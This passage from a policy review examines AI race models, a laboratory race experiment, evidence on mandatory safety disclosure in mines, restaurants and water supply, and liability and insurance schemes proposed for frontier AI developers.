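Between 10% and 20%, the leader's best choice depends on what the rival does after it catches up. If the rival also slows down, the leader has traded its lead for lasting safety, and both firms are better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period without risk. In the paper's numerical example, a leader that slows down against such a rival gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Liability produced the same coordination game when L was between 2 and 3, but here it arises without a court.

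The firms must also start close enough to the threshold. In the example with a 15% risk, two evenly matched firms already above it would pause if safety research needed less than about a year to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race, because pausing would mean forgoing growth while remaining exposed to the danger. Faster safety research shortens the wait and also lowers the boundaries between the regions. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would drop to 5% and 10%.

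Information has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, partly because capability means something different. In their model, an advanced team could be careful and a backward team careless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can be careful only by staying near the threshold, so a rival that sees its capability also sees whether it has shown restraint. Because the race continues, the rival can then respond.

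### Hiding a model until its release

Developers' internal models are usually more advanced than the ones they sell. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it earns no profit and creates no risk.

Pacing now depends on a threat. Each firm advances with the threshold as long as its rival appears to do the same, but if it discovers a breach, it races forever. The lag weakens this threat. A firm that races secretly for two years while its rival moves at half speed gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress. The rival cannot close the gap afterwards, because it cannot go faster than full speed.

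Suppose the annual risk is 12% and the other numbers are as before. Honest pacing is worth 5 years of current profit. Cheating is worth 4.8 if the rival finds out after six months, but 5.4 if it finds out after two years. The longest lag at which pacing can last is about 13 months. That limit varies a great deal with the risk:

| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
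|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, however short |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Rapid disclosure therefore matters most when the danger is barely great enough to make restraint worthwhile. Firms that consider the danger small will race even if each can see everything the other does, while firms that consider it very large can hold back without seeing much. In this version of the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

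The assumption that an AI model creates no risk before its release is convenient but doubtful, because a company can lose control of a system it uses only internally. Without this assumption, rivals would have another reason to want to know about each other's internal models, but a company racing in secret would also face danger sooner, which might discourage cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing themselves to reveal internal progress. They suggest an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside organisation with access to a developer's unreleased work, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The commitment matters because a firm that can withdraw whenever it likes can send the evaluator away and then start racing. Its rival would notice the departure but would no longer know how fast the firm was moving. A legal duty to disclose is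 harder to leave than a voluntary arrangement.

### Slow news and mistrust

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a harsher race. The paper opens with a conversation at Davos in January 2026, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In its model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and the firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

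If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. At some level of technology, a firm would no longer find it worthwhile to continue if its rival had stopped. Each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too, so neither goes further.

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped loses customers to its rival in the meantime, and the danger continues. With the profit figures used above and a 50% annual risk of disaster while either firm is advancing, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than two and a half years. If the firms do race forever, disaster is certain to come eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop may still exist, but nothing in the model ensures that the firms will choose them.

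Faster detection prevents endless racing in this example, but each firm is still tempted to stop second because doing so gives it a small advantage. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the firms exceed the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

This conclusion changes if each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop. Two sensible firms could still stop together on an agreed date. But if each can detect a stop fairly quickly, each is tempted to keep going on that date and stop only after confirming that the other has. A short wait does little harm and protects the firm from stopping alone, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

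In one of the paper's examples, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being sensible. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop together, although endless racing is also possible. So little trust can be enough because the danger in the example is extreme. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it arrives faster still, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and wait for the rival to follow. Moderately fast disclosure can thus be worse than slow disclosure if firms distrust each other. The exact numbers mean little, but the reason for the gap is convincing. A report may arrive soon enough to encourage a firm to let its rival stop first, but too late to make stopping first worthwhile.

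### Seeing that a rival is about to win

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can share a market for years. Monitoring poses a different danger when one competitor is about to take everything. Tan (2025) considers that case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the race model in the previous section. Tan expects verification of AGI research to slow a race during development, but warns that it destabilizes the final stage, when one player is ready to break away from the other.

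In the earlier example with a prize of 15, leading was worth −6.5, following −10 and mutual waiting 0. A player should therefore wait as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 65%. If monitoring finds no preparations, both players' estimates stay below that threshold. But if monitoring reveals that one player is about to deploy, the other has reason to deploy immediately, although both would have preferred to wait.

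Tan proposes combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser. If the follower were guaranteed a quarter of the prize in this example, leading would be worth −9.9 and following −6.6, so neither player would want to go first, and learning that a rival was ready would not cause an early release. Liability that falls on the leader alone would also make an early release less attractive.

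Tan appears to disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about whether danger can restrain a race at all. In Tan's model, doubling the loss from the catastrophe leaves the advantage of going first unchanged at 3.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raising the annual risk from 5% to 25% turns a race that nobody can stop into one that the firms stop themselves. Part of the difference is that Tan varies the size of the loss, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its probability. Changing the probability has a slight effect even in Tan's model.

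The more important difference is that a pause achieves nothing in Tan's model, because the rival will go ahead anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down limits the danger immediately, because its own system is the most advanced. It also stays in business. A rival that catches up then has a reason to slow down too, since a disaster would destroy its future profits as well.

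Without those features, Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave much like Tan's. A firm cannot reduce the risk by pausing when it is level with a rival that will never slow down, so it races in the region between 10% and 20%.

Tan offers a different explanation for a similar disagreement with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, the model describes players deciding whether to enter a race, whereas in a race already under way each player must assume that its opponent is accelerating. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are already racing and can still slow down, so timing alone does not explain the disagreement. The outcome depends on whether the rival would respond to a pause and whether a firm that paused would survive being overtaken.

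For now, several developers sell competing models and regularly overtake one another, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's market than to a contest with one permanent winner. Tan's warning would become more relevant if developers came to believe, even wrongly, that the next release could be decisive, because the fear of losing everything is enough to make a player release early.

### People in a laboratory race

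*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth round on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied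 players got 50 each.

Unsafe choices put only the winner at risk, or both players if they tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of losing everything earned in the race, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
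|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

The last two columns follow from the rules of the game. With a maximum risk of 90%, two consistently unsafe players could expect only about a ninth of what two consistently safe players would get, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% treatments, and found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, produced significantly more unsafe choices than the other two.

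The prize may explain why the higher risks deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win. Even in the 90% treatment, that choice carried only a 10% risk of losing everything and raised the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99.

Participants could see their rival's last choice, which is information about safety practice, and their rival's progress, which is information about capability. The rival's last choice had the clearer effect. In a regression that controlled for race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

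The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, despite the paper's title. In the most detailed regression, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third if both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to the mechanism in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

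The researchers found both effects in exploratory analyses, which they chose after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading the effects as causal. Unsafe play also put nobody else at risk, so the experiment did not include a shared catastrophe. Most importantly for disclosure, every participant saw all the information. A test of disclosure would have to hide the rival's choices or progress from some pairs and compare them with the rest.

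*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with seven language models and found no common strategy. Some models could state the rules but not keep track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how developers would behave.

### What to disclose, to whom and how fast

These results favour disclosing whether a developer is keeping to a safety standard or an agreed pace over disclosing its position in the race. Rivals need to know about a developer's restraint because they can sensibly match it. The exact size of a lead is less useful to them and may tempt a developer that is behind to cut corners. But the two kinds of information cannot be separated completely, because checking a limit on capabilities requires measuring them.

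An evaluator or regulator could deal with this by examining internal models and telling competitors only whether each developer had stayed within the limit. None of the race models includes such a report. But it would give Fudenberg and Koh's firms the information they need to sustain pacing, while withholding most of the information that leads the trailing team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model to abandon safety. A report that only the regulator saw would not reassure rivals in the same way, unless they trusted the regulator to punish a breach itself.

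Warnings that a developer is about to release something dangerous should go first to an authority that can stop the release. A competitor that receives the same warning may be able to respond only by releasing its own system sooner.

The reports also have to cover models before deployment, and arrive before a developer can build a lead that its rivals cannot close. In the example with a 12% annual risk, a yearly report would arrive just in time and a report every two years would be too late. If developers mistrust each other, the reports need to arrive even sooner, because a developer will stop first only if it expects its rivals to learn that it has stopped, and to stop too, before it falls far behind.

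## What mandatory safety disclosure did in mines, restaurants and water supply

Laws that make AI developers disclose their safety practices are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. However, economists have studied how businesses in some older American industries behaved before and after comparable duties began. The results are mostly encouraging, but the improvement that the best-known study attributed to disclosure probably had another cause.

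### Mine owners' financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about the financial industry. Mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must now list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their filings. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

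The federal mine inspectorate had already been publishing this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so finding a parent company's overall safety record took some work. The rule is therefore an unusually good test of whether it matters where safety information appears.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, using data from 2002 to 2013. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the comparison mines. Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work fell by about 13%.

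The improvement came at a cost to coal mines, where output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to the comparison mines. This raised labour costs by an estimated 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the calculation in the text shows that it is the cost as a share of revenue.) Competitors that did not report to the SEC were exempt from the rule, so it may have put the companies it covered at a small disadvantage.

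Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations, and their checks make the result fairly convincing. Minor citations fell too, which suggests that inspectors had not started recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies the publicity. The two groups of mines also responded in much the same way after a 2006 mining disaster, which had caused similar public anger and led to a law that covered all mines. This is evidence against the explanation that anger after the later disaster put more pressure on companies with publicly traded shares.

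Investors seem to be part of the reason. In the two days after a company disclosed an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41% relative to the market. The drop was about 2% for a company's first disclosure and 0.55% for later ones. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the inspectorate's website, share prices did not measurably react. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment.

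A 0.41% fall in share price takes $41 million off the value of a $10 billion company. By comparison, the inspectorate fined the whole industry about $152 million in 2011. Like the fine for skipping a test in the payoff example, a lower share price penalizes carelessness before a disaster happens. However, the evidence for the average price drop is statistically weak, and 114 of the 151 companies made no such announcement in the years studied. Those companies may have improved safety to avoid having to make one, or their executives may have paid more attention to safety once they had to certify the figures every quarter.

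### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County passed a rule requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, though each city in the county could decide whether to adopt it. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but until then restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

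Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) reported that after the grade cards were introduced, inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. It also reported that an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not varied with hygiene scores before the cards. The findings on scores and revenue come from comparisons among restaurants within the county. For hospital admissions, the comparison groups were the rest of California and patients with other digestive illnesses.

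The hospital finding mattered because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient. It also influenced policy as nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over adoption and found that officials or commentators had cited the hospital finding in 61% of them.

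Ho and colleagues planned to build on the finding with a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but discovered that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked different, they collected data covering a much longer period and found that Southern California had experienced one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the mid-1990s. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch.

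Illness was therefore already falling when grading began. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its rate of salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then applied the 2003 statistical model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy in those years. The model estimated that grading had reduced hospital admissions there by 24% to 27%, the same range it gave for Los Angeles with the same data.

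The model also assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but foodborne admissions fell there while admissions for other digestive illness rose. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group, the estimated effect of mandatory grades was zero.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) pointed out that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and Northern California. They suggested that the grades might also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the supposed effect appeared at full strength across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. According to the 2003 study, about 85%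 of the sampled Los Angeles restaurants had no grade card on an average day in that quarter. So few cards seem unlikely to have reduced illness as far away as San Diego.

The criticism is persuasive, but it does not prove that grades had no health benefit. The margin of error around the zero estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, the higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. As Christensen and colleagues mention, Jin and Leslie themselves found that inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cutoff for a better grade.

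### Water suppliers' reports to customers

In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of drinking water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Smaller suppliers that did not have to mail reports are the natural comparison, though they may also have less money and fewer staff.

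Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) add that the effect was somewhat stronger for violations of health standards. They extended the research to the whole country because results from one state may not hold elsewhere. The published version, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), found no evidence that suppliers had reduced the violations customers were most likely to notice while neglecting others.

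The effect in Massachusetts is the largest of the three, even though water customers have the least power, since a household can rarely change its supplier. Managers may have feared complaints to local politicians. In that case, the response might be stronger where customers were wealthier or more politically active, but Baker and colleagues found no difference by customers' demographic or political characteristics. Managers may simply have disliked having to tell customers about a violation.

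### When only the reported figures improve

Businesses can also improve their reported figures without becoming much safer. A US factory generally has to report its releases of a listed chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of industrial pollution, only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical a year. If a factory cuts the amount of a solvent it processes from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, its releases into the air might fall from 5,000 pounds to about 4,600, but the register will show a fall from 5,000 to nothing. Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method of estimation can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same.

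Attempts to improve disclosed figures can do harm. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about their patients. A hospital can raise its survival rate by turning away the sickest patients, without getting better at surgery.

An AI developer could do something similar by dropping a test that its model was likely to fail, or by classifying a serious incident as minor. The mine study reduced this risk by counting only injuries that are difficult to conceal. Federal law also helped, because it punished failing to report an injury or misreporting one with up to five years in prison.

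### Three conditions, applied to AI

Disclosure can change a company's conduct only if it includes a measure that lets outsiders compare companies, and if someone who reads it can penalize poor safety.

| Industry | Comparable measure | Main readers | Cost of a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Federal inspectors' citations | Investors | Lower share price |
| Restaurants | County inspectors' grades | Customers | Lower revenue |
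| Water | Violations of federal standards | Households | Unclear |

The mine rule shows most clearly that it matters who reads a disclosure. Inspectors were already issuing citations and fines before 2010, and the main change was that investors began to see them.

AI safety documents do badly on the first condition. Developers largely choose their own tests and describe the results in their own terms, so a reader cannot easily tell which of two models is safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. The governor of California requested the report, and Daniel Ho, who worked on the restaurant re-analysis, was a senior adviser. Until that science improves, even an independent inspector could not give a model a grade as dependable as a count of mine citations.

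Business customers, journalists, researchers and rival developers read AI safety documents, but few people outside the field will find and understand a long technical report. In that respect, it is more like the mine inspectorate's website than a card in a restaurant window. Investors may also react less than they did to mine safety. Share prices generally responded more strongly to a danger announcement when mining was the company's main business, so bad news about an AI model might barely affect the share price of a large company that earns most of its money elsewhere. A developer that is not publicly traded has no public share price for the news to affect.

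The third condition is the hardest to meet through publication alone. A developer that truthfully reports weak safeguards loses nothing unless customers leave, investors sell, victims sue or a regulator steps in. Business customers may stay if the danger is mainly to other people, and victims can usually sue only after they are harmed.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which publication is only the first step. They want independent checks of developers' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for outside evaluators. These measures would make it harder to publish a false or incomplete account. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, which existing regulators could use to decide when to act. This system would come closer to meeting the third condition, provided the regulators have the power to impose penalties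 and are willing to use it.

### Harms too rare to count

Mines, restaurants and water suppliers have frequent problems that researchers can count. The mines covered by the SEC rule had about 1.45 serious injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. With thousands of mines to compare, researchers could detect a 13% reduction.

An AI catastrophe would be much rarer. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and disclosure reduces that chance by 13%, to 0.87%. Over ten years, ten developers would cause an average of one catastrophe without disclosure and 0.87 with it. To tell these rates apart by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need data from more than 80,000 developer-years under each policy.

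The mine study has a similar limitation. The United States had five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few to show whether a rule prompted by an explosion made explosions less likely. Fewer everyday injuries would not show this either, because preventing falls takes different precautions from preventing a build-up of gas.

Regulators could instead count smaller AI failures, such as failed safety tests and incidents that caused limited damage. But nobody can yet check whether fewer of these failures mean a lower risk of catastrophe, whereas Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations.

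Even a count of small failures could mislead, because it might rise when more people use a model or when its developer gets better at finding problems. The developer that looked hardest for failures could then appear to be the least safe. Mine researchers adjust for such effects by dividing citations by hours of inspection and injuries by hours of work. AI regulators would need similar information about how much people use each model and how thoroughly its developer monitors it.

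## Nuclear power, oil wells and compulsory insurance

Disclosure does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a firm without enough money cannot pay the full damages, however strong the evidence against it. The usual remedy is to require firms that do dangerous work to arrange funds for damages before an accident happens. Owners of American nuclear reactors and Texas oil wells have worked under such rules for decades, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

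### How reactor owners pay for one another's accidents

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable liability insurance, which the market did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the damages that reactor owners can owe after an accident and requires them to secure funds up to that limit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each plant must first carry as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens.

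| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the plant | $500 million |
| Payments from 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion |
| Limit for one accident | about $16.3 billion |

Federal regulations, as published online in the government's eCFR, still set the private insurance at $500 million. This coverage is cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million per plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

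Victims of a large accident might have to wait for compensation, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and collecting the whole shared layer would take more than six years. If damages exceeded the limit, Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not say where that money would come from. No accident has yet required money from the shared layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million.

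Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims can count on the money, whereas through ordinary lawsuits they might receive it later or not at all.

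Both sides have a point, because the Act raises the amount victims can collect but lowers the amount a careless owner can lose. Under ordinary law, a company with one reactor and $5 billion in assets could lose everything it owns after a $90 billion accident. Under the Act, it would lose the reactor and owe at most about $166 million beyond its insurance. But the Act raises one term of L, the chance of having to pay, because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

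The shared layer also gives owners a reason to watch one another, because a company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. But it would owe the same amount for an accident at its own plant. A company with a single reactor saves only about 1% of the shared layer by preventing its own accident, which is a weak incentive compared with full liability.

Evidence that the shared layer has made owners watch one another is indirect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, insurers owned by their customers. Members of a mutual share its losses, and Trout lists peer pressure as one reason mutuals prevent accidents well. Nuclear operators have a mutual, but it insures damage to their own plants, so any peer pressure among them could come from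 the mutual as easily as from Price-Anderson.

The evidence is better for the pool of companies that sells the private liability insurance. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports, which suggests the inspections detect real differences in safety.

### What happened when Texas oil producers had to post bonds

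An oil well that no longer produces has to be plugged, or it can contaminate groundwater. A small company can avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well for the state to deal with. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all producers to have a bond or similar insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a company's finances and safety record.

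In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects by comparing companies that already needed a bond with otherwise similar companies that did not need one yet. Both groups existed because, from March 2002, each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, and companies could not change them.

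Many small producers left. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the rule added about 5 percentage points to an annual exit rate of roughly 10%. The increase was concentrated among the smallest companies:

| Companies, by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
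| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smaller 80% of companies also cut their oil and gas output by about 5% when they came under the rule. When they renewed their licences in neighbouring years, their output fell by only about 1%, which could have been chance. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The production that stopped altogether was mainly high-cost and may have done more harm than good.

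The environmental improvement was large. Companies leaving the industry had been orphaning about 16 wells a month, which fell to about 3 afterwards. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Small drillers committed fewer violations of water-protection rules, while large drillers' record did not noticeably change. The American Economic Association notes that part of the improvement came from the companies with the worst records leaving.

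The evidence on exits and output is the strongest because it uses the assigned renewal months. The figures for orphan wells compare the years before and after the rule, so something else, such as a change in oil prices, could have contributed. But large companies' rate of abandoning wells hardly changed, which makes an industry-wide cause less likely.

The rule did not fully solve the problem of orphan wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state still had nearly 8,900 of them, and that at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024. A bond pays only up to its stated amount, and the state cannot use a new rule to collect from companies that have already disappeared.

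The Texas rule raised L, the damages a firm could pay, and worked much as Shavell's theory predicts. It also had an advantage that an AI rule would lack, because insurers knew roughly what it cost to plug a well and could look up how a driller had treated its previous wells.

### What AI developers can insure against

AI developers already carry ordinary business insurance. A policy for professional errors may pay if a carelessly built AI agent gives a client false information or makes an unauthorised transaction. General liability insurance may pay if AI inside a physical product injures someone, and a few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. According to Trout, very few policies mentioned AI at the end of 2025, but insurance brokers expected ordinary policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far.

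That was beginning to change as losses mounted. Trout writes that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, planned to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A developer renewing its insurance in 2026 therefore cannot assume that a policy covers AI just because the main text does not mention AI. Some insurers have started to sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks, but these are still unusual.

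Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also cap the payout on any single claim. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% for cover against professional errors. Trout expects that nobody would offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover without government pressure.

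No legislature appears to have required frontier developers to buy insurance. The frontier AI laws of California and New York require disclosure but do not require insurance.

### A narrow and expensive mandate

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not finance the research, wants legislatures to change this. Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a firm whose losses are insured has less reason to prevent them. This is called moral hazard. Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

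A law requiring many AI companies to carry, say, $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm would probably fail that test. Insurers would compete for customers and learn about the risks only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

Trout's alternative would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of $2 billion or more, with no exclusion for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The market would not supply this cover on its own, so legislators would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers did not. Either way, one specialised insurer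 would probably cover all the frontier developers, and it could not survive if it waited for a catastrophe to learn about the risks.

Such insurance would raise the second term of L, the damages the firm can pay, but not by much. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones and charged the careless ones for their full added risk, this cover would raise L from 1 to 1.1 (0.01 × 220 × 0.5) for the developer with $200 billion in the earlier example. For a start-up with $5 billion, L would rise from 0.025 to 0.125. Both values are well below the 2 needed to stop cutting corners from being the dominant strategy.

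Trout accepts that $20 billion is small compared with the largest developers' resources, and does not argue for insurance on the grounds that they could not pay. Trout expects insurance to help more by correcting overconfidence and funding safety research that no company would finance alone. The premium alone would be only a modest incentive to be careful. Even if a careful developer paid 6% for $2 billion of cover and a careless one paid 10%, the difference would be only $80 million a year.

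The insurer's power to refuse cover matters much more. If the law required insurance before a model could be released, a developer refused cover would lose the whole payoff of 8 from being first. The insurer would in effect be granting licences, and the rule would work only if the insurer knew which safety practices to demand and was willing to turn away one of its few customers.

### Making rivals pay the shortfall

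Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something closer to Price-Anderson's shared layer. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models the proposal on state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

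Suppose that two developers can each pay $200 billion and one causes a $500 billion accident. It pays $200 billion and its rival pays another $200 billion, so victims collect twice as much. But the careless developer's own L is still 1, since it loses everything it has in either case. What changes is that a developer also expects to lose 1 when its rival cuts corners. These are its payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
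|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 6 | −1 |
| **Firm cuts corners** | 7 | 1 |

Cutting corners is still the dominant strategy. The new charge appears in both rows of the right-hand column, so it cancels out when the rows are compared, as the shared catastrophe did in Tan's model. Shared liability raises the damages the industry can pay without raising the amount an individual developer saves by being careful.

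The scheme therefore depends on developers acting on their new stake in one another's safety. The payoff from mutual care is now 5 higher than the payoff from mutual carelessness, compared with 4 higher if each developer is liable only for its own accidents. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, hiring outside auditors and sharing tools for controlling AI systems. If they also agreed on a penalty for cutting corners, and a careless developer expected to pay more than $2 billion, each developer would do better by taking care, whatever the others did.

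But developers already stood to gain 4 from such an agreement and have struggled to make one. A way to enforce the agreement would help more than a somewhat larger gain. Friedman's proposal would be more useful if the law enacting it also gave the auditors access to each developer's models and made the agreed penalties enforceable in court.

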